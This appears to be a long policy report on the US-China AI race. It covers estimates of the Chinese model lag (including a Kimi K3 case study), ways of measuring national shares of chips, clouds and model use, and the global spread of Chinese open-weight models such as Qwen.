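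Other estimates are the judgments of insiders. Zhang Yaqin, founder of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, gave an estimate in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Best models since 2023, on its own index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
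| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on government tests | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Amodei in Axios, May 2026 | The most dangerous cyber capabilities | 6 to 12 months |
| Zhang in China Daily, October 2026 | Large models in general | 2 to 3 months |

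### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests can change the measured lead by six months. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public set of graduate science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78. A laboratory can tune its model to a public test, and once every good model scores above 90 percent, the test can't show much of a gap between them.

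CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead is better evidence than DeepSeek's figure of two months, even though CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

Some analysts report the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to China Daily. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March, Fortune (2026) reported, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. That percentage depends on where the rating scale starts. The American lead was 39 points, which on the usual scale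 for such ratings means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

A lag measured in months can mean either how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, or how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American one. Most published figures measure the first. A government that wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself needs the second, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

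In mid-2026 the forward figure, the time trailing models would need to reach the current frontier, was about twice as long as the backward one, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had moved the American frontier a long way in April. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level between late December 2026 and March 2027, some nine to eleven months after its release. Epoch AI's data show a similar difference for open-weight models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured that lag looking backward and found an average gap of 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed open-weight models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

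### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release its weights within two weeks. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol was then a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old.

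Outside testers confirmed some of this. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons of code for web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. David Sacks, who noted that no Chinese model had led the web code ranking before, called the result "concerning". K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes a chip run a model efficiently. This skill matters for the frontier because researchers who can write kernels quickly can test more ideas on the same chips.

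Moonshot's 35 tests of K3 left out much of what the model does badly. Of these, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, few involved serious mathematics, and none covered cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3's cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 did not turn any of them into an attack that let the attacker run code of their choice, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into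 a small, badly defended network.

Axios presented K3 as a sign of how quickly the lead of six to twelve months that Amodei estimated could shrink. But Amodei was talking about dangerous cyber capabilities, and K3's best results were in other skills. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is less favorable to his estimate. CAISI found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts it four or five months behind the model it matched. K3 did better than GLM-5.2. Amodei's longer estimate is plausible if he meant the time China would need to match Mythos Preview.

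The next American releases left K3 further behind. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, and Moonshot still had no successor to K3. On Epoch AI's index K3 was about as capable as an American model from early February, so by early December it was roughly ten months behind. The gap for China as a whole was probably smaller, since DeepSeek and Z.ai had both released new models in the autumn.

### What closes the gap

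Followers learn from what leaders publish and sell, as DeepSeek did when it matched OpenAI's o1. scaling01 calculated that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than the American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. This may be because following is easier than leading, but the tests in that index are also easy to train for, and scaling01 looked only at the two Chinese laboratories that had improved fastest.

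Knowledge also flows from China to America. Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers with their models, and Graylin notes that the American company Cursor built a coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Distillation is more contentious. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Events in November 2026 suggest that it matters a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy, which slowed Moonshot's work, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The same safeguards contributed to delays to Z.ai's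 next flagship, GLM-5.5. Still, a student model can't reproduce everything its teacher does, and its developer needs chips to train it.

Chinese laboratories have also used more American chips than the export controls were meant to allow. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centers were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia and that DeepSeek used banned chips. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

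Graylin argues that denying China chips doesn't preserve a lead, because the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. But if the best Chinese models depended on American chips all along, the controls leaked, and the narrowing doesn't show whether controls that held would preserve a lead.

The falling cost of AI also helps followers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. A capability that only the richest laboratory can afford to run widely this year will be affordable for many others next year. But lower costs alone don't bring followers closer to the frontier, because the leader gets the same savings and can spend them on harder tasks.

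### What widens it

Anthropic cites an estimate, based on an analysis of the two companies' plans, that Huawei's output will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Nvidia would then produce 25 times as much as Huawei in the first year and 50 times as much in the second, and this leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. This ratio is lower because it covers all the computing power each country can use, whoever made the chips. Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose both figures to support them, but even 11 to 1 would be a large advantage.

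A country with an eleventh of the leader's chips could run a given capability as widely as the leader does today after only about 11 months, though by then the leader would be running something better. This estimate assumes that the whole 13-fold yearly fall in cost came from needing less computing power.

Test scores don't rise in proportion to computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only five points lower on the index. Extra computing power matters more for running many copies of a model.

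The gap could widen if the leader's best models speed up its own research. In scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. This is consistent with a growing lead, but Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a single estimated score, for Mythos Preview, and falls to 18 without it. Chinese researchers can share some of the benefit because, according to Anthropic, they use American models to speed up their own research.

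Rivals can't learn from a model its maker withholds. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. The forecast was that China would match it in nine to eleven months, which becomes roughly ten to twelve and a half when counted from that date. In late June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). scaling01 suspects that K3 looked close to the frontier partly because American companies were holding back their best systems. American laboratories also test more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 guesses adds another month to their true lead. But withholding a model also keeps customers from using it, so extending a lead this way can reduce adoption share.

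A new American rule has restricted how much computing power foreign data centers can rent to Chinese companies since November 19. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun using its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips, but the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

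Longer intervals between releases matter because a laboratory falls another month behind for every month it releases nothing better. K3 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out. If each successor also starts five months behind, the lag will average eight months with a release every six months and 11 months with one a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. These forecasts assume that Moonshot can't replace the lost chips, and it is already trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

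## Measuring national shares of chips, clouds and models

If Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, rents Nvidia chips in a European data center, a statistician could credit those chips to the United States, whose company designed them, to Taiwan, where TSMC made them, to Europe, where they are installed, or to China, whose laboratory uses them. The right choice depends on the purpose of the count. Someone forecasting Moonshot's next model needs to know who uses the chips, while an official who wants to stop further deliveries needs to know who designs and makes them.

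### Chips by designer, owner and location

Epoch AI publishes the fullest figures on AI chips, with separate databases on who designs them, who owns them, where they end up and who uses them. To add up different types of chip, it converts them into *H100-equivalents* by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

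Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. American companies therefore designed about 97 percent of this computing power and Huawei about 3 percent. Nvidia's share was 65.5 percent. The 85 percent that people often quote for Nvidia is higher because it covers only GPUs and leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs.

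Counted by designer, the United States was already well past the 80 percent that David Sacks set as his test of winning.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The estimates rely on the chips' on-paper specifications and count all delivered chips, including any that haven't been switched on. Epoch tracks only the five largest designers, so its data include Huawei but no other Chinese chipmaker.

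Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI found. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But owners often rent out their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the computing power they use.

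Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to measure where AI computing power is located. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

| What Epoch AI's unit measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, shipments in late 2025 | About 97% | About 3% |
| Owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
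| Location, chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, states that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number. China's chips are weaker on average, so counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double its share.

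### What outsiders can't see in China

Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. In a separate study, it estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The world total was about 20 million, based on Google's holdings of about 5 million, which were roughly a quarter of it. Adding the median estimate would raise China's share from just over 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, and adding the highest would raise it to about 13 percent, still far below the United States' share.

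Customs records can mislead too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). An analyst who trusted the Malaysian figures would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country. Newer claims are hard to add to Epoch's totals because they use different units. For example, Nanos, Patel and Sherman report in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

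A model's weights can also provide evidence of which chips a company used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined published weights for traces of their initial values, then looked for the hardware that would reproduce those values. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow into China. Their earlier models matched the older Hopper chips. But weights can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data center elsewhere, such as Malaysia.

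Nearly all these figures omit rented chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates cover only hardware physically moved into China, and its ownership figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A US government agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound.

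Even chips bought by companies in the United States can be hard to assign to a country. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. A count by location would assign their chips to the United States if the chips stay in California, while a count by ultimate owner would assign them to China.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar mismatches around the world. They divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country occupies. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine elements, but only one of those is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies occupy one, but four are carried out in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. They caution that having a headquarters or factory in a country doesn't prove that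 its government controls the activity.

Manufacturing complicates the American lead in the same way. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore notes in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (2026) that Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan, on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and on Asian companies that assemble its servers. Counting by manufacturer would shift most of America's 97 percent to Taiwan. Capri doesn't expect Taiwan or South Korea to use that position against the United States, since both earn a great deal from it.

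### Clouds by revenue

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, ranks cloud companies by what businesses pay them for infrastructure services. Worldwide spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 percent each, and six other Chinese companies had about 1 percent each. The rounded shares of all the companies on the list add up to about 79 percent for American companies and about 10 percent for Chinese ones.

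Cloud share figures cover far more than AI. A retailer that stores old invoices with Amazon adds to America's share even if it never runs an AI model. But the figures exclude Meta's use of its huge number of AI chips, because Meta has no cloud business.

Synergy may also count some money twice. Anthropic appears on the list with 2 percent, but it rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google. If a bank paid Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passed $60 of it to Google, for example, counting both payments would turn $100 of final spending into $160.

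Measuring market share by revenue gives extra weight to customers in rich countries. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, from 2025, describes the American cloud market as far larger than the whole Asia-Pacific region's. American companies are therefore strongest where people spend the most, and their share of revenue is little help in predicting who will supply cloud services to Kenya.

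China's home market also distorts the figures. In 2017, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share* found that the leading companies were much the same in every region except China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese providers have 10 percent of the world market and earn nine-tenths of their revenue at home, while foreign providers earn almost nothing in China. The Chinese providers' share of the market outside China would then be only about 1 percent. Someone asking whether Indonesia depends on Chinese clouds needs this second number, which Synergy's worldwide ranking doesn't give.

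### Models by users, tokens and revenue

Nobody has a good figure for each nation's share of the world's model use. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports come closest to covering the whole world. They estimate how many people in each country use generative AI. The estimates start with anonymized data from Microsoft's products and are adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

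The adjustments matter most where people use few Microsoft products. For China, Microsoft's figure of 15.4 percent and the Chinese count of 42.8 percent are too far apart to treat either as settled, even allowing for different definitions.

Even perfect estimates of this kind wouldn't measure adoption share, because they don't show whose AI people use. A lawyer in Nairobi would count as one Kenyan user whether she used ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Download counts for open-weight models do show who made the model, but one download might serve a single student or a million customers.

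Tokens, the unit Sriram Krishnan proposed, come closer to measuring actual use. But outsiders can count them only on the few platforms that publish their traffic, such as OpenRouter, and it is easy to lose track of which total a percentage refers to.

Suppose Chinese models process 70 percent of the open-model tokens on one platform, and open models process a third of all its tokens. If nobody there uses closed Chinese models, the Chinese share of the platform is:

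0.70 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23, or about 23 percent

A headline could accurately report 70 percent. If the platform processes 1 percent of the world's tokens, the Chinese traffic on it is only about 0.23 percent of world use. The other 99 percent of world use could be almost entirely American or mostly Chinese.

OpenRouter's users also may not be representative of AI users worldwide. Developers choose a service like this because they want to compare models and switch between them, so they are more likely than most people to try something cheap and new. The data leave out office workers who use only ChatGPT, hospitals that run Qwen on their own servers, and almost everyone in China. Leaving out the ChatGPT users makes the share of Chinese models look too high, while leaving out the other two groups makes it look too low.

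Equal numbers of tokens also don't mean equal amounts of work, since a model that reasons at length may use several times as many tokens as another for the same answer. Prices per token differ even more. If the Chinese models in this example cost a tenth as much per token as the others, their 23 percent of the tokens would bring in about 3 percent of the revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or about 9 percent of the total for all eight. Revenue is a fair way to compare the businesses, but it probably understates how much people use Chinese models, because their prices are low and companies that download open weights often pay the developer nothing.

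### One request at three layers

In CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that the country whose agencies and companies generate tokens most effectively will be the leading power. They also note that many American businesses have begun to try Chinese models on American platforms. The tokens from those models could count as American or Chinese, depending on whether they are classified by the data center's location or the model's origin.

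A single request can add to different countries' shares of chips, clouds and models. Suppose a Brazilian retailer sends a question to a DeepSeek model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. An American company designed the chips and Amazon owns the cloud, so the request adds to the American share of both. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the request also adds to the Chinese share of models. If the retailer switches to Claude on Bedrock, its requests add to the American share of models instead, but the chip and cloud shares don't change, so a government that tracked only those two would miss the switch.

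Chinese AI models reach users abroad largely on American hardware, which Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick consider a contradiction in American strategy. Their *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) explains that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks also serve Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run them.

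The new American rule on remote access will do little to change this, because an American company can still download a finished Chinese model and sell access to it. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick conclude that success at one layer is undermining American goals at another. China's share of models and America's share of chips can even rise together, because people use more AI when a Chinese model is cheap, and serving the extra requests takes more American chips.

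Capri sees the same arrangement as American strength. He thinks the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the data centers, clouds and cables that the models depend on. He points out that American law can require an American cloud company to hand over data it holds abroad, which could include a user's questions and a model's answers. The law would apply to the Brazilian retailer's request even though the model is Chinese.

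It is less clear what China gains from such a request. Feldgoise and his coauthors mention soft power and revenue. Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it once their annual sales exceed $20 million, but a laboratory that releases its weights without such a condition earns nothing when Amazon runs them. The three analysts are more convincing when they warn that chip exports don't prove the American stack is winning, since a high share at the chip layer can hide a failure at the model layer.

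### Beyond chips, clouds and models

The research firm Rhodium Group thinks Washington concentrates on these three layers partly because they are where America does best. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* divides the stack into eight:

- critical raw materials, with products such as magnets and batteries
- energy
- semiconductors, including older kinds of chips
- cloud infrastructure
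- AI models
- networks, such as mobile equipment and undersea cables
- connected devices, meaning smartphones, PCs, drones and industrial robots
- digital applications and services

China is much stronger on this longer list. It dominates the supply of raw materials, magnets and batteries, and is strong in wireless networks and device manufacturing. A robot maker in Ohio may have the best American model and still be unable to build its robots without Chinese magnets.

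Rhodium compares the two sides by converting market shares into scores from 0 to 4 and averaging them. The semiconductor score, for instance, is the average of the scores for chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication, each of which is an average over particular products.

Rhodium compares China with a bloc called the G7+, which consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. This avoids the need to decide whether to credit an Nvidia chip to California or Taiwan, because both are in the bloc. But it assumes that the bloc's members will act together. Rhodium concludes that many American strengths depend on these partners, and that China is the only country with a credible path to supplying most of the stack by itself.

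Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Exposure differs from market share because it depends on how much of an economy would suffer if the supply stopped.

An average can hide a shortage of one essential input. If a bloc scores 4 on nine essential inputs and 0 on a tenth, its average is still a high 3.6, but a factory that needs all ten must close when the tenth runs out. Rhodium's average scores are a good guide to which side has more industry, but its discussion of individual inputs such as magnets is a better guide to which side could hurt the other.

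### Matching the measure to the claim

People on each side of the dispute about AI and national power make several different claims, and each claim needs its own number.

| Claim | Measure that fits it |
|---|---|
| A nation's laboratories can build the best models | Computing power they use, whoever owns it and wherever it stands |
| A government can stop supplies to foreign buyers | Share by designer and manufacturer, and how soon buyers could find a replacement |
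| A government can seize or regulate the AI on its soil | Location of the chips |
| Foreign customers pay for a nation's research | Revenue from outside the home market |
| Developers abroad build on a nation's models | Tokens or active users outside the home market, by model |
| A nation's own economy benefits from AI | Firms and workers using AI, whoever made it |
| A nation can withstand a blockade | Its weakest essential supply |

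Strategists who prioritize frontier leadership mostly need figures on who uses AI chips, which Epoch AI began estimating in September 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the world's top developers. These estimates don't add up to a national total, but they are closer to what determines the next model than any count of who owns the chips.

Strategists who put adoption first have excellent data on chips and reasonable data on clouds. For models, they need to know how many tokens people outside the United States and China process with American models and how many with Chinese ones. The companies that run the models know their own counts, but nobody has published the totals for each country.

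## The spread of Chinese open-weight models and the American response

In the summer of 2025, Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads, and their lead has grown since. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and assigned each one to the country where its maker is headquartered. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while those of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. European models had 163 million by March 2026. Chinese models accounted for about 62 percent of downloads during those 12 months.

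Developers also make new models, called derivatives, by adapting published ones, usually with further training, as the makers of Sunflower did in Uganda with Qwen. Chinese models were the starting point for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Downloads and OpenRouter traffic are both skewed samples of AI use, but both show the Chinese share rising at roughly the same time.

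Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, about 82 percent of the Chinese total. Its lead comes largely from small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The skew toward small models is even stronger in Hugging Face's summer report, which covers every kind of model. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads of models of known size, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*. A model with under a billion parameters can run on a phone. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to who leads at the frontier, though they do indicate whose models developers use for cheap, routine jobs.

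The trend did not reverse later in 2026. Constellation Research reported that in the summer Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000, so the company must be counting more generously than Hugging Face does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that seven of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models.

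In South Korea, a close American ally with its own AI companies, developers now publish more models built on Chinese models than on American ones. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2 percent and the American share 79.5 percent. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reported these figures in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but they come from a South Korean think tank.

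### Use in science and business

Download counts don't show whether anyone used a model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) looked for evidence of use in 21 million scientific articles. Software searched the text for the names of models. Trained classifiers then removed false matches (most papers that mention "solar" aren't about the SOLAR language model), papers that mentioned a model without using it, and statements that a chatbot had helped with the writing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

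Dunivin focused on papers that used only one family of models, because a paper comparing ten models reveals little about which one its authors prefer. In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of these single-family papers used an open-weight model. Of those open-weight papers, 60.5 percent used a Chinese model, and half used Qwen. OpenAI's GPT models still accounted for 44 percent of all single-family papers, down from 81 percent in 2023.

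Much of the Chinese models' success in science comes from their use by scientists in China. After adjusting for date, field and other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 percent of 2026 papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Of the papers with no visible link, 18.5 percent used a non-Chinese open-weight model, such as Llama, about twice the share that used a Chinese one. The 60.5 percent figure partly reflects how much AI research takes place in China.

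By contrast, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) concluded in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. However, for company papers at least, they traced references to models, and a researcher can refer to Qwen without running it. Dunivin's study is the better guide to adoption because it separates use from mention.

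Jin and colleagues found that developers in the two countries took up new open models at similar rates just after release, but that growth leveled off sooner in the United States. They also found many references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude in American patents, and almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and they warn that patents probably understate commercial use by a good deal. Publication delays may add to the undercount. The American patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most of those written since Chinese models took the lead would still have been unpublished in late 2026.

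Other business data suggest that companies do use open models, though less readily than developers try them. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, an American platform for building and hosting websites. In a survey of professional developers for Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacles developers cited most often were infrastructure costs (27 percent) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26 percent). Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. These figures cover open models from every country.

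### Why developers choose them

Price is the most obvious attraction. 凤凰网科技, citing Hugging Face's autumn figures, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41. A company with thousands of such tasks would save about 70 percent and complete almost as many. The saving can be worthless on harder work, such as a test of scientific computing on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Many companies therefore use both kinds of model, as did half the developers in Mozilla's survey.

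Open weights also let users keep data on their own servers, retrain the model for a local language or trade, and continue using it whatever its maker or the maker's government decides. A hospital that can't send patient records abroad may care more about keeping data on its own servers than about price. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a technology company shouldn't rely on a system it can't control for its core abilities. His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in promoting this view, but users of hosted models do risk losing access.

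American open-weight models offer these advantages too. GoTo, in Jakarta, used Meta's Llama for a locally hosted model that works in Indonesian languages. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower has since switched to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, explains that Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and handle speech as well as text, which matters where fewer people can read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

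### What China gains

Chinese companies have earned little directly from the models they give away. Moonshot is trying to change this with its license for Kimi K3. Most people may use, modify and sell the model freely, but large hosts have to negotiate terms with Moonshot. According to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, this applies to hosts that, together with their affiliates, have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months from all sources, not just K3. Every large cloud company is therefore over the threshold from the first day.

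In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, and some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals. China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reported that the talks with these three companies were at an early stage.

中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账* (2026) explained that the two sides still had to agree what the percentage would apply to. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use K3, and running the model costs Amazon $60. Moonshot would get $30 if the 30 percent applied to the whole payment, but $12 if Amazon deducted its costs first. Moonshot's bargaining position isn't very strong, because Amazon also offers Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen.

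Outside hosts are useful to Moonshot even when they pay it little, because they can serve users that it can't. K3 became popular on Hugging Face within weeks, but it is far too large for most users to run themselves. Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). At least ten other companies, including the American firms Together AI and DigitalOcean, now offer K3, and many of them run it on their own chips.

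China may also gain from what users learn. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Jin and colleagues found some support for the first half of this loop. In every size class they examined, the best versions of open models retrained by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. The gain was largest for small models, which are Qwen's strength.

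But when outsiders publish an improved model, Google's engineers can study it as easily as Alibaba's can. Private information about what customers ask for and where the model fails them is more valuable. The company that runs the model collects this information, and for many K3 users that company is American. Moonshot evidently wants some of this usage data, since access to it was another unsettled point in its talks with the cloud companies.

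China's gain in reputation is easier to see. President Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's annual AI conference for the first time in July 2026, where he promised support for open-source models and presented AI as an "international public good". Moonshot launched K3 as the conference opened, and the news contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes the conference as part of a campaign, centered on developing countries, to build an alternative to American influence over AI's rules. Free models make that offer more believable, and the Chinese government gets credit for models that private companies paid to develop.

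There is less evidence that open models help China attract talent. They do give Chinese engineers an international audience, and foreign students who learn on Qwen might be more willing to work for Alibaba. But Dunivin's figures suggest that the scientists who rely most on Chinese models already work in China.

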